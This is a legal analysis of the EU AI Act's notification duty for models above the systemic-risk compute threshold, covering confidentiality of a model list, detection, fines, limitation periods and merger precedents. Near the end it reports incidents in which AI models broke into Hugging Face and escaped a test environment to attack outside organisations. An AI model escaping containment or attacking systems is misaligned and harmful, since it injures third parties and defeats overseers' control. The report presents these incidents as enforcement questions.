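Companies that modify other developers' models have the most concrete need for a list. If they don't know the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a substitute limit to decide whether their modification used enough compute to make them providers. This limit is a hundred times higher for systemic-risk models than for other models, and without a list, companies may not know which one applies.

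A list would also let outsiders check whether the notification duty works. A researcher could compare it with an independent inventory, such as Epoch AI's, and ask the AI Office about the differences. A model might be missing because its provider did not notify the Commission, because the provider successfully contested the classification, or because the researcher's estimate was wrong.

The European Commission has set up confidential channels that partly serve this purpose. People who work with a provider can report a suspected breach through its whistleblower tool, and companies that build AI systems on others' models have a separate channel. However, these companies can't easily report a missing notification because they can't see which models providers have told the AI Office about.

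One argument for secrecy is commercial. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* points out that trade secrets keep their value only while they stay secret, and warns that transparency duties could erode a company's competitive advantage. Another argument is that thieves would learn from a list of models in training which companies have new weights worth stealing, possibly before those companies have finished their safeguards.

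The strongest argument for confidentiality is probably its effect on early notice. Providers decide for themselves when a run has become "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, and the AI Office has few ways to check their judgement before training. If a notification led to publication, providers would have a reason to decide as late and write as little as possible. The Office would lose some of the warning that the notification is meant to give it.

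All these arguments for secrecy are much stronger before a model's release than after it. The Commission could keep planned models off the list and add each one when it reaches the EU market, with the provider's name and the names of the products that come from the same pre-training run. That would give modifiers and researchers most of what they need and do the provider very little harm. Publishing the notification date as well would show outsiders how much warning the Office had, but providers could fairly object that it would also reveal how long they take to develop a model.

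The parameters and training data should stay confidential even after the model's release. Someone who modifies the model may want this information to estimate the original training compute, but the total in FLOP would be just as useful for that purpose and reveal less about the design.

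## Consequences of a late, missing or misleading notification

If a provider doesn't notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk and, since 2 August 2026, fine the provider. But the Commission first has to learn that the model exists and roughly how much compute its training took, and before release the provider may be the only one who knows.

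### How the Commission can find out

Released models are the easiest to check, because the AI Office can compare the notifications it has received with outsiders' published estimates of training compute. If an outsider puts a model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate could be ten times too high and the model would still be above 10^25. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 is much weaker evidence, because the model could be below the threshold if the estimate is even slightly too high. The Office can't tell from an outside estimate when the provider first knew that the model had reached or would reach the threshold, so it needs the provider's own records to decide whether a notification was late.

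Some providers will reveal a missed notification themselves by sending the Office a Model Report or a serious-incident report about a model they never notified. The Office will then ask why. This is unlikely to expose a company that is deliberately hiding a model, but it could easily expose one whose safety and legal teams don't talk to each other.

The scientific panel can also send the Office a qualified alert under Article 90 of the AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier, even if the model has caused no harm. The panel has to state the facts and its reasons in the alert, and would mostly have to rely on public information.

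For a model that is still in training, the best source is probably an insider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure channel that the Commission opened at the end of November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They can write in any official EU language. An engineer who has seen the compute estimate on an internal approval form could send a copy to establish both the amount of compute and the date. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, only this one of the AI Office's three reporting routes allows anonymity.

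The other two routes are poorly suited to a missing notification. Anyone can use the general complaint tool, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the complaint must concern an AI *system* that the Office supervises directly, such as a product a developer has built on its own model. A complaint about the model alone may not qualify.

The third route is for companies that build AI systems on other companies' models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel as covering breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which leaves out the notification duty in Article 52. The Act itself seems broader. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 89(2) lets these companies complain of any infringement of the Act by a model provider. A company that suspects a missing notification can rely on that provision,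 or it can complain that the provider is breaching Article 55. A provider that hasn't notified a model may well not be meeting its Article 55 duties either.

The AI Office has limited staff for enforcement. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new enforcement team at 38 people.

### The information requests of August 2026

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider, without first receiving a tip, for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the Act. This includes compute estimates, training plans and the dates managers approved them.

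It first used this power on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office, each letter was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, says the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It didn't write to every provider, because it had already been in close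 contact with some of them.

None of these accounts mentions notification, but the letters aren't public, and some may have included questions about it. The closest evidence is Mätzler's remark that the Office expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk by now. The extra questions show that the Office already had a view on which providers have systemic-risk models. A company that received the extra questions but has never notified the Commission of a model should check its training compute at once.

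Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. Virkkunen said in early September that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

### Designation for failure to notify

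The Commission has been able to designate unnotified models under Article 52(1) since 2 August 2025, a year before it could fine their providers.

If the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, it treats the extra duties as having applied since the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The model entered the systemic-risk tier on that day by operation of law, and the decision only confirms it. Otherwise, a provider could postpone its duties to test the model, report incidents and secure the weights by not notifying the Commission. For a model designated under Annex XIII, the extra duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

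Suppose Quillmere had never sent its notification. Its model passes 10^25 FLOP on 3 May 2027, goes on sale in the EU on 1 June and plays a part in a serious cybersecurity breach in July. The Commission finds out in the autumn and designates the model on 15 November. Quillmere's duties date from 3 May, so it should have reported the July breach. Failing to report it is a separate infringement, which by November could easily be a bigger problem for Quillmere than the missing notification.

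Quillmere would also be in a weaker position to contest the classification. Article 52(2) lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", and Quillmere didn't send a notification. It could still present them in a late notification or when the Commission consults it on the draft decision. But it couldn't count on a later reassessment, because the Commission would designate the model under Article 52(1), and the reassessment procedure covers designations under Article 52(4).

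The Act gives the Commission no express power to order a provider to notify. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw a model, but it can't require compliance with Article 52, which contains the duty to notify. This matters little in practice, because the Commission can request the same information under Article 91 and reach the same classification by designating the model.

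### The size of the fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | €15 million |
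| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

Article 101 doesn't set a lower maximum fine for smaller companies. For most other fines under the Act, Article 99(6) gives small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, whichever of the two limits is lower, but that rule covers only fines under Article 99. A start-up that has raised enough money for one very large training run but has annual sales of only €5 million could therefore be fined €15 million, three times its turnover. To get a smaller fine, it would have to rely on the principle of proportionality, which the Commission must respect when it sets the amount. Under that principle, a fine that bankrupts a company over a two-page document would be hard to defend in court.

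The ceiling can also vary a lot depending on which year's turnover the Commission uses, since AI companies grow fast. Article 101 doesn't specify which event the financial year must precede. In EU competition law, it is the year before the Commission's decision. If the same applies here, a company with a turnover of €400 million when it should have notified and €4 billion in the year before the decision would face a ceiling of €120 million instead of €15 million. The article also doesn't make clear whether the turnover is the provider's alone or its whole group's.

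Article 101 gives no formula for setting a fine below the ceiling. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with proportionality and appropriateness. It must also take into account commitments the provider has made to it under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. In its guidelines, the Commission says more cautiously that commitments a provider has *implemented* under the Code may reduce a fine. The Code has no commitment to notify on time, so a signatory shouldn't expect much credit for its Code commitments in a case that is only about notification.

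Both Article 101 and the 2026 implementing regulation mention "periodic penalty payments", which in other areas of EU law are daily sums that a company owes until it complies. But Article 101(1) lets the Commission impose only fines and sets no daily rate. The Commission therefore probably can't charge a provider for each day that it fails to notify, except by treating a longer breach as more serious.

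### Late, missing and false notifications

Article 101 makes no distinction between a late notification and a missing one, but the factors for setting the amount do. The Commission would also need different evidence for each kind of breach:

| Breach | What the Commission has to show | What would make it more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Late notification | The date on which the provider knew, or could have known, that the model would reach the threshold | Months of delay, or a filing only at release |
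| No notification | That the model is above the threshold | Ignoring the Article 55 duties as well |
| False or incomplete notification | That the information was wrong and that the provider was at least careless | An error that changed how the Commission treated the model |

A company that notifies four days late because it counted from the wrong management meeting has done almost no harm, and the Commission would gain little from fining it. But if the company notifies four months late, on the day it releases the model, the AI Office gets none of the early warning that the duty exists to provide.

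A provider that discovers that it missed a past notification should notify the Commission immediately. The Act has no leniency programme that promises a lower fine for coming forward, but a late notification limits how long the breach lasts and makes it harder for the Commission to argue that the provider was hiding the model.

Under point (a) of Article 101(1), the Commission can fine a provider that infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act. Under point (b), it can fine a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It is unclear whether that last phrase covers false notifications, since a notification isn't a reply to a request.

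Those words seem to cover only information the Commission has requested, although read alone they cover any information a provider supplies. They appear in the same sentence as a reference to Article 91, which requires the Commission to warn companies of the fines for incorrect answers to its requests. The European Commission's own summary of point (b) also refers to providers that don't properly provide "requested" information. On this reading, most false notifications would fall under point (a). A notification that gives a false compute figure or leaves out the method infringes Article 52(1) because it doesn't contain "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the requirement.

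The maximum fine is the same under both points, so the choice between them usually won't matter. It could matter if the false statement concerns something that Article 52(1) doesn't require. Suppose a provider reports its compute correctly but attaches invented benchmark results to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The provider has met its duty to notify, so point (a) fits only if the Commission can show an infringement of Article 52(2), which lets providers present arguments but doesn't expressly require them to be true. Point (b) would fit much better if it covers such statements. The Commission can avoid the problem by using an Article 91 request to ask the provider to confirm the results. If the provider repeats the false results in its answer, point (b) clearly applies.

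### Honest mistakes

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Being unaware of Article 52 would not be a defence, because a company that spends millions on training a model can be expected to check which laws apply.

An honest but wrong estimate is harder to judge. Suppose a provider carefully estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't notify the Commission, but the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. On a strict reading, the provider has infringed Article 52. But the error is about 16%, well within the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines, and the provider can hardly have been negligent if its estimate was as accurate as the Commission asks. The EU courts also generally hold the Commission to its published guidelines unless it has a good reason to depart from them.

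The margin doesn't excuse a careless estimate, even if the error is small. In the earlier example of a model with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer that forgot everything except pre-training would report 9.0 × 10^24, which is only about 14% off. But it would have left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning that it knew about and that the Commission expects it to count. A finding of negligence would be fair because the figure would not reflect the developer's best judgement.

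Even a good estimate protects the provider only until it has better information. Once the training logs show 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider knows it has passed the threshold, and it is at least negligent if it then waits another two weeks to notify the Commission.

Negligence is more doubtful where the rules are unclear. A company that left rollouts out of its compute count in 2025 has a decent defence if it wrote down its reasons and asked the AI Office for its opinion. Without a record of its reasons, it would find it harder to show that it had considered the question.

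### How a fining case works

The Commission's 2026 implementing regulation sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). That was eight days after the Commission's power to fine took effect.

The Commission formally starts a case by opening proceedings. It can send information requests and evaluate the model before then, so a provider may have been answering questions for months by the time a case opens.

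If the Commission still suspects an infringement, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. If the findings arrive on Monday 6 September 2027 and the Commission sets the minimum period, the period runs from Tuesday 7 September to Monday 27 September. The Commission can extend it if the provider asks before the deadline and gives reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late.

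The reply has to be in an official EU language and can be at most 50 pages long, not counting annexes that serve only as evidence. That should be plenty for a notification case. The useful annexes would be the dated compute estimates, the approval forms and the record of what the provider left out. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close the proceedings with a formal decision. It can reopen them if, for example, the provider gave it incomplete or misleading information.

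In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs evidence that, at first sight, the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing notification may be easy to establish, but the urgent risk has to come from the model itself. Interim measures would make sense, for example, if the Commission learned from a whistleblower that a company was about to release an unnotified model with strong hacking abilities and no safeguards.

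A provider might challenge the Commission's new power to block a release. The Act lets the Commission adopt detailed rules for fining proceedings, and this power seems to go beyond such rules. But the Commission can already restrict or withdraw models under Article 93, so the new power extends the Act less than it first appears.

A provider that is fined has two months to challenge the decision in the General Court. In most cases, EU judges can only uphold or annul a Commission decision. For these fines, Article 101(5) gives them unlimited jurisdiction, so they can also raise or lower the amount.

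### How long the Commission has to act

Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, the Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it ends. Each request for information, request for access to a model, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to ten years in total. Time while a court is reviewing the Commission's decision doesn't count.

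These rules raise the question of whether, if a provider never notifies the Commission, its breach ends when the two weeks are over or continues until it files.

EU merger law points to the first answer. In the Marine Harvest case (2020), the Court of Justice treated the failure to notify a merger as an infringement that happens at a single moment. If the same were true under the AI Act, the period for Quillmere would start in late January 2027, just after its deadline, and end in January 2032. The Commission could do nothing about the missing notification if it first heard of the model in 2033.

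Under the AI Act, it seems better to treat a failure to notify as a continuing breach. In merger law, a company that goes ahead without approval also breaches a separate ban on doing so, and that breach continues. The AI Act has no such ban, so if the failure to notify ended as soon as it occurred, the time limit for fines would favour the companies that hid their models best. The duty to notify also still has a purpose after the deadline, because the AI Office needs to know about a model for as long as it is in use. The European Commission seems to share this view. Its guidelines say it will fine providers "who are not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026, which assumes that an old omission can still be a breach.

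A false notification is more like a single act, because it is complete once the provider sends the document. So the five years probably start on the day of filing, unless the notification was so defective that the provider still hasn't met its duty to notify.

The Commission also has five years to collect a fine once the decision is final.

### Breaches that began before August 2026

The Commission couldn't investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines during the first year of the duty to notify (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

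A company that should have notified the Commission in August 2025 but did so in March 2026 is almost certainly safe from a fine, because it complied before the Commission could impose fines. There was also no penalty for this breach in March 2026, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The EU courts extend this principle to large administrative fines.

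A company that still hadn't notified the Commission by 2 August 2026 risks a fine, unless its model is one of the older ones that have until August 2027. The company could argue that its breach was complete in August 2025 and that a fine would punish it retroactively. That argument fails if not notifying is a continuing breach. In that case, the Commission should probably count only the time since 2 August 2026 when it sets the fine.

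The company would gain little even if the argument succeeded. The Commission could ask it under Article 91 for the training compute of all its models, and it would have to answer truthfully or commit a new infringement. Its duties under Article 55 would also continue, so the Commission could fine it for neglecting them after August 2026.

### What happened in merger cases

The Commission has never fined anyone for breaching the AI Act's notification duty, but it has long experience with companies that fail to notify mergers or mislead it about them. Those cases help explain how the Commission thinks about such breaches, but they are of very little use for predicting the size of a fine under the AI Act.

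Altice, a telecoms group, agreed in December 2014 to buy the Portuguese operator PT Portugal. It formally notified the deal in February 2015, and the Commission approved it that April. But the contract had already given Altice a veto over parts of PT Portugal's ordinary business, and Altice had used its influence, for example by giving instructions on a marketing campaign. In 2018 the Commission concluded that Altice had started to carry out the merger before notifying it, and fined the group €124.5 million, half for failing to notify in time and half for going ahead without approval. The EU courts upheld both findings but reduced the fine for failing to notify in time from €62.25 million to about €52.9 million. The General Court made part of that reduction because Altice had told the Commission about the deal early and on its own initiative.

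Altice did notify, so its case is closer to a late notification than to a missing one. It shows that the Commission may impose a large fine even if it approves the deal. It also shows that one course of conduct can lead to two fines, which could happen to an AI company that neither notifies its model nor meets its Article 55 duties.

Late notice of a merger does more damage than late notice of an AI model. A company isn't allowed to complete a large merger until the Commission approves it, and two businesses are hard to separate once they have combined. An AI provider doesn't need approval to train or release a model. The maximum fine for failing to notify a merger is also much higher, at 10% of turnover.

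Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp is the better comparison for false information. In 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match Facebook accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that matching the accounts had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known it. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving wrong information twice, once in the notification and once in reply to a request. It reduced the fine because Facebook admitted the infringement and cooperated. The merger approval stood because the Commission hadn't relied on the wrong information alone.

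That fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's turnover, and the maximum under merger law was 1% for each of the two infringements. Merger law treats misleading information much more leniently than a failure to notify, whereas Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for both.

An AI company would be in a similar position to Facebook if it contested its model's classification and concealed a fact the Commission needed, such as having distilled the model from a leading one. The Commission might then mistakenly remove the model from the systemic-risk tier. A wrong figure in an ordinary notification is less serious if the model is above the threshold either way. In Facebook's case, the Commission learned the truth from a public announcement by the company's subsidiary. It could discover a misleading notification in a similar way, because AI developers often publish technical details, and a paper that gives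 a higher token count than the notification would be easy to spot.

### Cooperation or passivity

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider over a notification, opened proceedings about one, or designated a model because its provider failed to report it. There is no public evidence of any such step, but the Commission could have taken one confidentially.

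The Commission's first formal case will probably concern something other than notification. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies further questions in October. Bloomberg has since reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers.

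These cases could still affect notification. Both incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If the Commission and later the courts decide that providers have duties during internal testing, developers will find it harder to argue that they owed no notification before their models were on the market.

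The Commission relies on cooperation first. In its guidelines, it describes the Office's approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate", and Mätzler, who dealt with the Office on behalf of providers, found it very cooperative in the period before August 2026. This approach makes sense for notification. The rules leave open what "reasonably likely" means and whether rollouts count, and it would be unfair to fine a company for guessing wrong. A company that fears a fine will also consult its lawyers before telling the Office anything, and the Office learns more from a developer who calls to discuss a plan than from one who sends the legal minimum.

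Critics think the Office is too passive. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other organisations call for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell support the letter. The organisations also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute claims.

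Four months is too short to call the absence of fines a failure, especially as a single case needs an investigation, preliminary findings and at least three weeks for a reply. But the critics are right about verification. Cooperation works with companies that have already come forward, but it doesn't help the Office find companies it doesn't know it should contact. Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether there are any, because the list of notified models isn't public.

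The Office could improve this without fining anyone. In its next round of requests, it could ask every provider to list the models it has trained or plans to train with more than, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and to give the compute estimate for each and the date it was made. Careful companies would already have this information on file, and the request would lead others to find their mistakes while they were still easy to correct. A company that lied would be giving false information in reply to an Article 91 request, which point (b) clearly covers.
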